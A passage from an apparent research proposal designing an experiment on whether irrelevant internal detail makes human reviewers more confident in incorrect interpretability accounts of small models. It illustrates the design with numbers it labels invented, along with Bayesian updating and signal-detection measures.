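Suppose they choose 40 of these models and write four accounts of each: a correct one and an incorrect one, each with and without internal detail that is irrelevant to the claim. The incorrect accounts need to be believable, so a good source would be hypotheses that AI agents proposed and then failed to confirm, provided they are actually wrong. The irrelevant detail should be true, such as the size of the activations in each layer. Each reviewer sees only one account per model, ten of each kind, and doesn't know how many are correct.

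Reviewers first rate how likely each of two accounts is to be correct. They then see the result of an intervention for which the accounts predict different outputs, and rate both accounts again. The researchers tell them in advance that 90% of correct accounts and 20% of incorrect ones pass such tests. Some reviewers should give the second rating without seeing any result, since people may change their ratings just because someone asks twice.

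The following numbers are invented. Reviewer D can tell correct accounts from incorrect ones by reading, and Reviewer E can't. The second rating is the average rating each reviewer should give after using Bayes' theorem to update on the test result. For simplicity, the calculation treats all ten ratings of each kind as equal to their average.

| Invented average confidence | Correct, plain | Correct, with detail | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, with detail | Discrimination |
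|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer D, after reading | 72% | 74% | 40% | 44% | 31 points |
| Reviewer D, after the result | 85% | 86% | 21% | 23% | 64 points |
| Reviewer E, after reading | 68% | 80% | 66% | 80% | 1 point |
| Reviewer E, after the result | 84% | 89% | 34% | 46% | 46 points |

Reviewer E's confidence after reading averages 73.5%, although only half of the accounts are correct. Irrelevant detail raises E's confidence by 12 to 14 points and D's by 2 to 4. But it reduces discrimination by only 2 points for both, because it raises each reviewer's ratings of correct and incorrect accounts by nearly the same amount. Someone who measured only confidence would conclude that irrelevant detail misleads E much more than D, and would miss that E couldn't tell the accounts apart even without it.

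If reviewers also give a verdict, researchers can separate their ability from their willingness to accept accounts. Cai and colleagues did this for AI judges with two measures from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(share of correct accounts accepted) − *z*(share of incorrect accounts accepted)

*c* = −½ [*z*(share of correct accounts accepted) + *z*(share of incorrect accounts accepted)]

*z* converts a share into the matching position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means the reviewer accepts more readily. Suppose E accepts 7 of 10 plain accounts and 9 of 10 detailed ones, whether or not they are correct. Then *d*′ is 0 for both kinds, so the detail doesn't change how well E tells correct accounts from incorrect ones. But *c* falls from −0.52 to −1.28, so the detail does make E more lenient.

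The second rating shows whether an experiment can make up for poor reading. E's discrimination rises from 1 point to 46 because E takes the test result seriously, but E is still 12 points more confident in incorrect accounts with irrelevant detail than in plain incorrect ones. It would be a more serious problem if real reviewers started like E and hardly changed their ratings after a failed test, because better experiments wouldn't help them.

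This design's main weakness is that the models are small, averaging about two components to explain. Specialists might work out the mechanism themselves, which they could hardly do for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers could include some larger circuits, but they would then be less sure which accounts are correct. To find out whether reviewers respond to technical detail or just to length, they would also need a version with equally long irrelevant text about something other than the model's internals, such as the history of the task.
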